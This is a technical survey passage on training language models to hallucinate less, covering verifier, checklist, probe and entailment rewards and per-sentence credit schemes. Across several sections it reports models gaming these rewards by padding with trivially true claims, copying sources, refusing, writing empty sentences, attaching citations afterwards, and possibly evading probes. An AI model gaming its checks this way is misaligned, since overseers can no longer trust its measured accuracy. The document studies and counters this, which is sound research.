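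Fine-tuning on the selected answers accounted for 10.9 points of this gain, before any reinforcement learning. Following it with DPO instead of GRPO brought precision to 67.8%, almost the same as the main result, but the win rate was 37.8%. The DPO pairs ignored relevance, so a fairer comparison is GRPO with the precision reward alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. Sampling from the current policy may have raised the win rate somewhat, but the relevance term raised it more.

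VeriScore ran on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in training and on the smaller fine-tuned models of its original release in the evaluation. The evaluation version was held out from training but closely related to the training version, since both look for the same kind of claim, search Google and apply the same labels. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call the switch only partial evidence that the model had not adapted to one checker. GPT-4o's judgments were a more independent check, because the judge in training was the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The study had no human evaluation. Min and colleagues had put the cost of checking a long answer by hand at about $4.

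The results on Factory, the set with the hardest questions, are somewhat suspect. Precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, the largest gain of the six sets, and supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. Factory was also the only set where the win rate stayed below half, at 47.1%. The model could not look anything up, and it is hard to see how this training could have taught it a dozen more specific facts for each obscure question. Perhaps it already knew some of them but rarely mentioned them. It seems at least as likely that its answers shifted towards general statements, which are easier to support. The relevance term discourages this shift but does not rule it out.

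### All or nothing

Another way to keep padding from raising the reward is to give no partial credit. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) reward an answer with 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and with 0 otherwise. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. To save time, they collect up to ten web pages for each prompt before training. During training, a retriever picks the most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B, an open model, checks the whole answer against them instead of checking claim by claim.

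Under this reward, an answer with one detected error earns 0, however many true claims it contains. The lawyer's biography with six errors would earn 0 with or without its padding, while the three safe claims would earn 1, and so would "I don't know". This reward favours short answers more strongly than rewarding precision does. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being correct, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 35% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 4% of the time.

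The KL penalty must be strong enough to counter this tendency. In an ablation with a penalty weight of 0.001, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers, and raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. The main experiments used 0.001 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.003 for one with 4 billion, so a weight that prevents such answers in one model may not do so in another.

The table gives the results for the larger model, Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rate is the share of unsupported claims in long answers, or the share of wrong answers to short questions. In the AlpacaEval test, a language model judges the quality of responses to general requests.

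| Training | Long answers: hallucination (%) | Short answers: hallucination (%) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

On long answers, the two rewards reduced hallucination by similar amounts, but the VeriScore reward lowered general quality much more. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore began to give correct but irrelevant information and to replace specific details with broad statements that were trivially true. As they describe it, this baseline had no relevance term, so it corresponds to the precision-only model with a 43.5% win rate. The comparison therefore did not test the all-or-nothing reward against the full reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

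The claim counts are more convincing than the rates. In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims that disappeared were wrong. Models from the GPT-4.1 family checked the claims, so the result does not depend on the verifier used in training.

The short questions came from PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. On these, the model improved mostly by declining to answer, which it did on 55.2% of PopQA and 27.5% of GPQA. Among the PopQA questions it still attempted, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The number of correct answers fell by less than 15% on either set. When told to give its best guess, the model scored 20.6% on PopQA, against 20.2% before training, so it had not lost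 the knowledge behind the answers it withheld.

The evidence that quality was preserved is weaker than it appears, because training stopped if any of ten general benchmarks fell by more than 10%, and the same benchmarks were then used to show that general ability had survived. It is also unclear which part of the design prevents gaming, though the method seems to need both a single check of the whole answer and a strict verdict. Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a threshold of 0.5 still lowered the quality of answers. Asking the whole-answer verifier for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict let the model exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

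A verifier that looks only for contradictions cannot catch an invented detail that no retrieved page mentions. VeriScore has the opposite problem, because it penalises true claims when the search finds no support for them. Chen, Asai and colleagues evaluated long answers by whether evidence supported each claim, and the hallucination rate still fell. At least on those questions, the model had not switched to claims too obscure to contradict.

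### Moving the search out of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do all their searching before reinforcement learning begins. For each prompt, they sample eight answers from the base model, extract the claims and check them against a local copy of Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and minor points from the supported claims and use the rest as a checklist for that prompt. They also train a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

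The reward then combines three scores, with weights that add up to 1. Checklist recall is the share of all checklist items that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the share of correct items among those the answer addresses. The truthfulness score is the small model's average estimate over all the answer's claims. Further terms cover general quality, format and excessive length.

Unlike a count of supported claims, the checklist ties the reward to the question. Facts about immigration law, for example, would match no item on a checklist about Leon Wildes. The checklist also limits which facts can be rewarded, because it can include only those that the base model produced in at least one of eight attempts. Li, Wang and colleagues intend this limit. They want a model to state facts it has already learned, and they accept that it will learn no new ones.

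The ablation on Qwen2.5-14B varied the weights. LongWiki, LongFact and Factory are sets of questions that call for long answers. Win rates are measured against the base model.

| Reward | FActScore (%) | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate (%) | Factory win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8 | 0.66 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
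| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 94.6 | 65.5 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 36.8 | 15.3 |

The model with the highest FActScore again had the lowest win rates. This time the problem was short answers as much as irrelevant ones, since recall on LongWiki fell by 44%. Training on the checklist alone gave good recall but hardly changed precision. The combination had a somewhat lower FActScore but kept the detail. Li, Wang and colleagues also report that training on FActScore itself consistently reduces recall, but in their results recall fell only on LongWiki and rose slightly on LongFact and Factory.

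Removing the search cut scoring time to 127 seconds per training step, from 1,056 with FActScore, after a one-off preparation of 20 hours. But the truthfulness model scores claims without evidence and was trained only on the base model's claims. As training changes the policy, its claims may become less like those. Checks with fresh retrieval at the end suggest that this did not spoil the result in these runs, but a longer run would need such checks during training.

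*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the checker to prepare training examples rather than to compute a reward. Its method, calibration-aware generation, starts from a model's own reasoning and answers. VeriScore scores each reasoning step by the share of its claims that are supported, and a program marks the step reliable if the score reaches a threshold and unreliable otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new. Fine-tuning on the marked reasoning and rewritten answers teaches the model to judge its own steps as it writes them and to leave doubtful material out of the answer. Some models then go through a second stage, in which they write their own responses and learn to match a stronger model's token probabilities on them.

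In a check of 1,000 examples, the rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 judged 96% of the rewritten answers to be fully supported by the original reasoning and answer. The checker scores the text only once, before training, so training can't reward the policy for outputs that fool the checker. The policy can still inherit the checker's biases, such as a preference for encyclopedic facts.

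Luo and colleagues evaluated the models with $F_1@K$. Qwen3-8B rose from 65.6 to 69.1 after fine-tuning and to 70.6 after the second stage. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 71.8 with fine-tuning alone. Brevity can't explain these gains, because $F_1@K$ depends on the number of supported claims as well as precision. But VeriScore, which produced these scores, had also labelled the training data, and its score does not measure padding.

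The same experiments tested rebuilt versions of the VeriScore reward and the all-or-nothing reward, and the results suggest that published gains do not carry over to every set-up. On Qwen3-8B, the two rewards produced $F_1@K$ scores of 65.2 and 65.8, hardly different from the untrained model's. On Llama-3.1-8B, both reached about 68. The Qwen scores do not necessarily contradict the original results, because a model that gains precision by making fewer claims can end up with the same $F_1@K$.

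### Probes instead of a search engine

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from these activations. If the activations differ between a date the model learned in training and one it fabricates, a probe can learn to detect the difference, even when the model's wording is equally confident for both. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes in place of a search-based checker. The experiments use Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

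The probes still learn from a search-based checker, but only before reinforcement learning. The model wrote about 77,000 long answers, from which Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted some five million checkable items, such as names, dates, citations and specific assertions. Gemini then checked each item twice with web search, and the item counted as undecided if the two verdicts differed. About 23% of the items were labelled unsupported. Prasad and colleagues used these labels to train one probe to mark where each item begins and ends, and another to estimate the probability that the item is a hallucination.

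For each unsupported item, the researchers told the model that a grader had flagged it and asked the model to maintain, correct or retract the claim. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions, and two more probes learned to predict these grades, one for corrections and one for retractions. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

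Reinforcement learning rewards these repairs, not the long answer itself. The policy writes an answer, the detection probes flag suspicious items, and the policy writes several repairs for each item. The reward for a repair is mainly the relevant probe's estimate of whether it succeeded. A language model also screens the repairs, so vague ones earn nothing and unreadable ones lose points. Retractions earn less than corrections because they are easier, and an adjustable penalty keeps them near 40% of the total. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing them using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

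The reported 58% reduction in hallucinations is for a larger system, not the trained model alone. As the system answers a question, the probes still flag items, the policy writes 32 candidate repairs for each, and the system inserts the one it ranks best before the answer continues. Of the 58 percentage points, 35 come from the effect of these repairs on what the model writes next, 13 from the repairs themselves, and 10 from the policy making fewer errors in the first place. The original model, with the same monitoring and its own inserted repairs, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from monitoring the answer as the model writes it, which requires no change to the model.

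The 10% reduction at least appears genuine. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before, and Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Scores on standard benchmarks changed by no more than about two points. The policy could not have raised its reward by shortening or padding its answers, because the reward covered only the repairs.

It is harder to tell whether the probes stayed accurate. Before training, the hallucination probe had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out answers, meaning it had a 94% chance of scoring a random hallucination above a random supported item. After training, 85% to 88% of the items it flagged in the finished system were real hallucinations, and it caught 56% to 61% of all hallucinations. These percentages can't show whether its accuracy fell, because they measure something different from AUC under different conditions.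 In the finished system, the probe uses the trained policy's activations and depends on another probe to locate the items. Training also never rewarded the policy for scoring well on this probe.

Training could push the policy to exploit errors in the repair probes, since their estimates were the reward. To protect the probes, Prasad and colleagues passed every repair through a frozen copy of the original model and gave the probes that copy's activations. The policy could therefore raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. After training, the probes selected about equally successful repairs from the policy's activations as from the frozen copy's, so the system can run without the copy. This shows that the two sources of activations are interchangeable, but not that the probes judge the new repairs correctly.

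Gemini's grades are better evidence, since they rose during training along with the rate of successful corrections. If the policy had mainly been learning to evade the probes, its corrections would have stopped improving under a separate grader. But the probes were trained on Gemini's grades, and the evaluation reused mostly the same prompts and tools, so any mistake the probes learned from Gemini would count as a success with both the probes and Gemini. Prasad and colleagues audited labels by hand to guard against this, and they accept that further training might teach the policy to evade the probes.

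## Rewarding support by the supplied sources

A checker of factual precision has to find evidence before it can judge a claim. When a model summarises an article or answers from retrieved passages, the evidence is already in the prompt, so a second, small model can score every sentence during training without a search engine. But the model being trained can raise this score by copying from the source, so a higher score may mean only that it writes fewer sentences of its own.

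### From entailment to a reward

Most of these checkers come from research on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). A classifier trained on human-labelled pairs of texts outputs a probability of entailment. To check an answer, a program gives the classifier the passages as the premise and each sentence of the answer as the hypothesis. Pham and colleagues count a sentence as supported if the probability is at least 0.5, and their reward $R$ is the share of supported sentences. They split long passages into chunks and keep the highest probability from any chunk. A sentence that combines facts from distant parts of a source may therefore fail even though the whole source supports it.

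*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes an early attempt, a 2018 summarisation model whose training reward was the entailment score of its summary. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues scored each finished summary with the logarithm of its entailment probability and added a KL penalty. The logarithm heavily penalises summaries that the entailment model confidently rejects. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of −0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6.

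The training data was XSum, a set of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary of the rest. The opening often contains facts that the rest of the article never repeats, and earlier work had found that the rest of the article entailed only about 20% of these summaries. Ordinary fine-tuning on them therefore teaches a model to add unsupported details.

Training with the entailment reward raised the share of summaries that the classifier accepted from 63.9% to 94.7%. The same classifier supplied the reward, so the human ratings are better evidence. Raters judged 27.3% of the summaries fully attributable to the article before this training and 56.6% after it. They also found more of the summaries salient and concise. The gain was real, although the classifier accepted far more summaries than the raters did. The summaries also shrank from about 22 words to 18,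 and the share of their words that appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%. A variant with a stronger KL penalty and less random sampling changed length and copying less, but raters judged only 39.0% of its summaries fully attributable.

*FEQA* (2020) had already observed that models make more factual errors as they copy less. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues built a control to measure how much of such a gain comes from copying alone. They divided the training data into four groups by how much the reference summaries copied, and fine-tuned one model on each group without trying to improve faithfulness. A method that is said to improve faithfulness should beat a control model that copies just as much. The table gives their results for Gigaword, a set of news headlines, with human judgements of faithfulness. The values in the last column are interpolated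 between the control models.

| Method | Words taken from the source (%) | Faithful (%) | Control with equal copying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Dropping training examples with high loss | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Training only on words a checker accepts | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Choosing the least copied summary a checker accepts | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

The two methods in the middle rows, both published as improvements, are more faithful than ordinary fine-tuning but not more faithful than the control. Ladhak and colleagues designed the last method, which chooses among the outputs of the four control models. It is less faithful than the middle two, but it is the only method that beats a control that copies the same amount.

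### The arithmetic of copying

Pham and colleagues found the same weakness in a reward for answering open questions from retrieved passages. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words fall inside word-for-word matches of five or more words with the passages, and authored otherwise. Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ authored, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of each that the checker supports. Then

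$$R = \frac{n_c s_c + n_a s_a}{n}$$

With $\rho = n_c/n$ for the copied share, this becomes

$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$$

If the checker marks copied sentences as supported more often than authored ones, the reward rises with the copied share $\rho$ even when the support rate for authored sentences, $s_a$, stays the same. For example, if $s_a = 0.70$ and the support rate for copied sentences, $s_c$, is 0.97, increasing $\rho$ from 0.39 to 0.73 raises the reward from $0.70 + 0.39 \times 0.27 = 0.81$ to $0.70 + 0.73 \times 0.27 = 0.90$, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

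The gap between $s_c$ and $s_a$ is large in practice. Before Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, had any training on the reward, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences the model authored on the question set ASQA, but only 4.2% of those it copied. Part of the gap reflects real errors rather than the checker's bias. In a separate collection of 131,000 sentences labelled by people, 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, against 1.9% of copied ones. Copying is a sound way to avoid mistakes, which is why copied sentences consistently earn more reward.

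Whether copying is a fault depends on the task. It was a fault in the study by Pham and colleagues, who had told the models to answer in their own words, but a lawyer who wants the exact text of a contract might prefer the copied answer. In either case, learning to copy does not make a model better at stating what its sources imply.

### What training did with the reward

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise $R$ in several ways. The table below shows the results on ASQA. A sentence is empty if the checker accepts it with only the question as evidence, and the table gives empty sentences as a percentage of the supported authored sentences. The last column is the share of expected short answers that appear in the model's answer. Unlike $\rho$, the copying column counts words.

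| Training | $R$ (%) | Words per answer | Words copied (%) | Refusals (%) | Empty sentences (%) | Expected answers found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 | 41.8 |
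| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO made the answers much shorter and almost doubled copying. A held-out checker alone would not have exposed the problem, because support for the sentences the model wrote itself rose from 82.5% to 96.1% under one such checker, MiniCheck-Flan-T5. But the share of answers with no sentences of the model's own rose from 15.4% to 81.0%, so the 96.1% figure covers only the remaining 19.0% of answers.

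The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier.

The copy penalty subtracted a multiple of the share of words that were copied from the reward. Pham and colleagues set the multiplier to the gap $s_c - s_a$ in the model's own samples, so that a copied sentence would receive no more reward than an authored one. The model then declined 64.5% of the questions. Refusals contain no copied words, so they avoid the penalty, and the average reward could have reached 92.0% only if the checker accepted most of them as supported.

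DPO did less damage than plain GRPO but also increased copying, even when the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair copied almost equally.

The shortcut also varied between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain GRPO raised $R$ to 99.8% and reduced copying from 45.5% to 4.6%. The scores for support and copying therefore both improved, even though the model had converged on sentences such as "A film was made." and its answers contained only 0.5% of the expected information.

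### Credit for authored sentences

GRPO contributes to the problem by giving every sentence of an answer the same advantage. In samples from the untrained models, Pham and colleagues examined the sentences whose probability GRPO would have changed. GRPO would have made 72.0% of the copied sentences and 58.8% of the empty ones more likely, compared with 75.5% of the authored sentences that had both content and support. Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the unit of comparison.

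Each sentence $y_s$ goes through three tests. It earns nothing if it is copied. It also earns nothing if the checker $g$ accepts it with the question $q$ alone as evidence, since such a sentence could be written without reading the passages. Otherwise its credit depends on the probability $p = g(y_s, P)$ that the passages $P$ support it:

$$\phi(p) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

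The credit is zero up to a probability of 0.5, then rises to 1 at a probability of 1. An ordinary pass mark would give a sentence that barely passes the same credit as one to which the checker gives a probability of 1.

ASC then pools the sentences from all the answers sampled for a question. A sentence's advantage is its credit minus the pool's mean, divided by the pool's standard deviation, and every token in the sentence receives that advantage. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

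In an invented example, a group contains two answers of three sentences each. The supplied sources support all three sentences in answer 1, so $R = 1$. They support two of the three in answer 2, so $R = 0.67$.

| Sentence | $p$ | ASC credit | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: copied | 0.99 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.93 |
| 1b: empty | 0.95 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.93 |
| 1c: authored | 0.90 | 0.85 | +1.00 | +1.13 |
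| 2a: authored | 0.98 | 0.97 | −1.00 | +1.43 |
| 2b: authored | 0.70 | 0.49 | −1.00 | +0.25 |
| 2c: authored, unsupported | 0.20 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

GRPO makes the copied and empty sentences more likely and two supported sentences less likely, because those two share an answer with an unsupported one. Under ASC, a sentence that fails any test always has the lowest advantage in the pool, and that advantage is negative whenever some other sentence earns credit. However, ASC does not set a minimum number of sentences for an answer, and it counts a close paraphrase as authored if the paraphrase avoids long word-for-word matches.

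### Results under other judges

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on two question sets and tested them on those and three others, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. The main judge, Gemma-4-31B, came from a different model family than the training checker. This table averages the results for Qwen3.5-9B over the five question sets. The error rate is the share of authored sentences that Gemma rejected, and the number of supported authored sentences comes from MiniCheck-Flan-T5. The "sentence reward" compares sentences as ASC does but omits the copy and emptiness tests and uses a pass mark of 0.5.

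| Training | Error rate (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied (%) | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.17 | 28.1 | 27.9 | 4.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.03 | 27.2 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.22 | 6.2 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.16 | 30.9 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.04 | 22.2 | 13.3 | 0.2 |

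The copy-penalty model has by far the lowest error rate because it declined four questions in five. Across all 20 combinations, the median reduction in error rate was 38% for ASC and 31% to 36% for the other methods, so error rate alone hardly distinguishes them. They differ more in the amount of supported writing. ASC increased it in every combination, by a median of 46%, and never increased copying, emptiness or refusals.

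Copied sentences are less likely to contain errors than sentences the model writes itself, so a model that writes more of its own could still give readers more errors. Pham and colleagues also measured the unsupported share of the whole answer, including copied sentences. That share fell in 18 of the 20 combinations and did not rise significantly in the other two.

The size of the gain depends on the judge. For Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5, a set of questions that ask for explanations, the error rate as judged by Gemma fell from 27.9% to 17.4%, a relative drop of 38%. Two human annotators, who did not know which model had written which sentence, rejected 33.2% of the original model's sentences and 24.8% of the ASC model's, a relative drop of 25%. The human sample was small, with one sentence from each model for each of 250 questions, but the difference is statistically significant. The fall in the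 error rate is more certain than its level. Before training, Gemma rejected 6% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences on ELI5, while MiniCheck-Flan-T5 rejected 29%. MiniCheck-Flan-T5 is also less independent than Gemma, since it belongs to the same family of checkers as the one used in training.

Judges comparing whole answers saw little difference in quality between ASC and the original models. Counting a tie as half a win, ASC won 51.0% of comparisons against the original models with Gemma as judge and 49.1% with Mistral-Small, a model from a third family. The sentence reward won 49.5% and 48.0%. GRPO with the KL penalty won only about 43% with either judge, although its $R$ was 92.7%, higher than ASC's 90.6%. Human annotators compared 75 pairs of answers, preferring ASC's in 22 and the original model's in 12, and judged the other 41 to be ties. Chance alone would produce a margin at least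 that large about one time in eight.

Removing parts of the method brought the expected faults back. Trained without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33.3% of its words, more than before training. Without the emptiness test, the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. The trained model showed little sign of gaming the copy test, since fewer of its sentences fell just below the threshold than the original model's did.

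Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their test results depend on the checker's accuracy, that they trained each baseline only once, and that they tried no model larger than 9 billion parameters. ASC also never rewards a refusal to answer when the passages lack the answer. The trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined. On those questions, Gemma preferred the refusal. A developer who needs such refusals would have to reward them separately.

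### Correct answers with invented support

The reward in those experiments ignored whether an answer was right. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) started from a reward that counted correct answers but ignored evidence. Its model is built on Qwen2.5-7B and answers medical exam questions. It searches guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and research abstracts, then lists claims, each citing a search result, before giving an answer.

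The researchers compared three versions of a model. The first was fine-tuned on examples filtered for correct answers and source support. The second had the same fine-tuning and was then trained by GRPO to answer correctly, and the third was trained by GRPO with an added reward for source support. The fabrication rate is the share of claims that have no citation or whose cited results do not support them, so it can include true claims. Evidence completeness measures how well the claims match a list that physicians drew up for each question.

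| Training | Correct answers (%) | Fabrication rate (%) | Evidence completeness (0–100) | Support rating (0–5) | Composite rating (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 | 3.25 | 3.42 |
| Reward for correct answers | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 | 2.82 | 3.65 |
| Reward for correctness and support | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by 5 points but nearly doubled the fabrication rate. The model had learned to answer from memory and attach citations afterwards. In one example, it recommended a suitable diabetes drug but gave the reduction in major cardiovascular events as 38%. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

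The composite rating rose by 0.23 despite this decline because it averages five ratings, three of which improved. Correctness, relevance and consistency rose by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.78, while support and the avoidance of overclaiming fell by 0.43 and 0.10.

The repaired reward makes credit for a correct answer conditional on support. An entailment model scores each claim against the results that the claim itself cites and keeps the highest probability. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support score $f$ is their average. If any claim falls short, $f = -0.5$. Leaving out two small terms for the relevance and number of searches, the reward is

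$$r = r_{\text{task}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[f > 0] + 0.5f$$

A correct answer whose claims all score 0.9 receives a reward of 1.45. If one of those claims drops to 0.3, the reward falls to −0.25, below the 0.45 for a wrong answer whose claims all score 0.9. Without the condition, the reward would fall only to 0.75, still more than the wrong answer receives. In an ablation, removing the condition raised the fabrication rate from 4.7% to 12.8%.

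This severity did not reduce accuracy at the chosen weight of 0.5. When Chen, Zhang and Cai doubled the weight, evidence completeness rose further, to 86.2, but accuracy fell by about a point and the model began to hedge.

A DeBERTa entailment classifier scored claims during training, while GPT-5.5 judged them in the evaluation. With Gemini-3.1 Pro as the judge instead, the fabrication rate was 32.5% for the model rewarded only for correct answers and 5.2% for the model also rewarded for support from the sources. Two physicians agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of a sample of 300 claims. The improvement therefore can't be just an adaptation to DeBERTa's mistakes.

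But the fabrication rate measures what the training rewards, which is whether a claim's own citations support it, so a model could lower the rate by making safe or copied claims. Evidence completeness is the better safeguard, since empty claims would match nothing on the physicians' lists. Copying appears to have changed little. A measure of overlap between the model's sentences and the best supporting evidence was 0.31 after fine-tuning and rose to 0.34. The correctness term may have helped limit copying, because a model can't earn it by copying at random.

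Chen, Zhang and Cai also tested whether the models used the evidence they cited, by replacing the search results with results for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell by about 5 points, to 69.4%, for the model rewarded only for correct answers, and by about 17 points, to 58.5%, for the model also rewarded for support. The drops are approximate because the accuracies with the original search results match the averages on the full benchmarks, while the test used 800 questions. Training a model to rely on its sources made its answers easier to verify, but also more dependent on the search finding the right sources.

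## Checking each reasoning step

A reward for correct answers can reinforce false reasoning. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of George Orwell's novel *1984*, which he wrote in 1948 and published in 1949. Suppose a user asks how many years before the year 1984 he wrote it. The correct answer is 36. A model reasons that Orwell wrote the book in 1949 and that 1984 − 1949 = 36. Both steps are false, but the errors cancel out, which they may not do on the next question.

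In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how often small reasoning models write unsupported steps when they answer questions about a news article. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged that the article supported 67.4% of the answers from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, but that only 6% of the chains of thought were free of unsupported sentences. Many of the unsupported sentences had little to do with the answer, so the researchers worked back from the answer to trace a path of the sentences whose removal most disturbed the model's predictions. Only 39.1% of these paths were free of unsupported sentences.

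To test whether such steps do harm, Nie and colleagues took correct answers with unsupported reasoning and had GPT-5.2 write new questions around the false step. The DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of them. But the researchers told GPT-5.2 to add distractors and kept whichever of five candidate questions caused the most errors. They did not test equally tricky questions built around sound steps, so it is unclear how many of the unsupported answers were due to the false step.

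Step-level scoring scores each sentence of the reasoning separately, usually with a process reward model, which rates steps instead of whole answers. Training can then treat sound steps differently from false ones in the same answer. A step's score is not evidence that the written steps determined the answer.

### Reversing the sign of a step

Li and Ng call their method Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). It starts from the reward described earlier, one point for a correct answer plus the average mark of the reasoning sentences. GRPO turns this into a single advantage $A$ for the answer. FSPO then adjusts the advantage for each sentence according to its mark $z$:

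$$\hat{A} = \begin{cases} |A| & \text{if } z = 1 \text{ (the evidence supports it)} \\ -|A| & \text{if } z = -1 \text{ (the evidence contradicts it)} \\ A & \text{if } z = 0 \text{ (neither)} \end{cases}$$

Each sentence gets its answer's advantage, with two exceptions. A supported sentence in an answer with an advantage of −0.6 gets +0.6, and a contradicted sentence in an answer with an advantage of +0.6 gets −0.6.

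Under this rule, training reinforces a supported sentence even if it is irrelevant and the final answer is wrong. It also reinforces a false step that the evidence does not mention, if the whole answer scored well. The faulty subtraction in the Orwell example is probably such a step, because a passage about the novel is unlikely to mention it.

Li and Ng trained on 2,000 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, using a small open model, HHEM-2.1, as the checker. They mixed in about 8,000 mathematics problems, trained with ordinary GRPO. The table gives scores before and after training. For TruthfulQA and HalluQA, the score is the share of answers that a judge model labels truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model picks the correct answer from two options, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

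| Model | TruthfulQA (%) | HaluEval-QA (%) | HalluQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains are large, but they compare FSPO with no training, so they include any improvement from the mathematics problems and the reward for correct answers. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Guessing would score 50% on HaluEval-QA, yet two of the untrained models scored below 40%, and a DeepSeek reasoning model that Li and Ng tested scored 11.6%. Some of these failures may have been unfinished or unreadable answers, which training can fix without making a model more truthful.

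A better comparison is with GRPO using the same summed reward but without the change of sign. With the Qwen base model, FSPO scored higher than both this version and GRPO with the answer reward alone on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500 throughout training. Li and Ng show these results only as curves, and only for that model. HaluEval-QA accuracy stopped improving at 2,000 factual training questions, and results with 4,000 or 8,000 were mediocre.

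### Restarting from the last sound step

FaithRL, the method of Nie and colleagues, also uses HHEM-2.1 to mark unsupported sentences. It then cuts the reasoning off just before the first one and has the model continue again from there. The two resulting answers have the same opening but different endings, so training can compare them directly from the point where the unsupported step occurred. If the original answer earns a reward of 0.2 and the new one earns 0.8, training in effect credits the shared opening with the average, 0.5, then marks the old ending down by 0.3 and the new one up by 0.3.

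Each reasoning sentence also gets an explicit reward. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1, including the sound ones. If the answer is correct, supported sentences get +1 and unsupported ones get −1.

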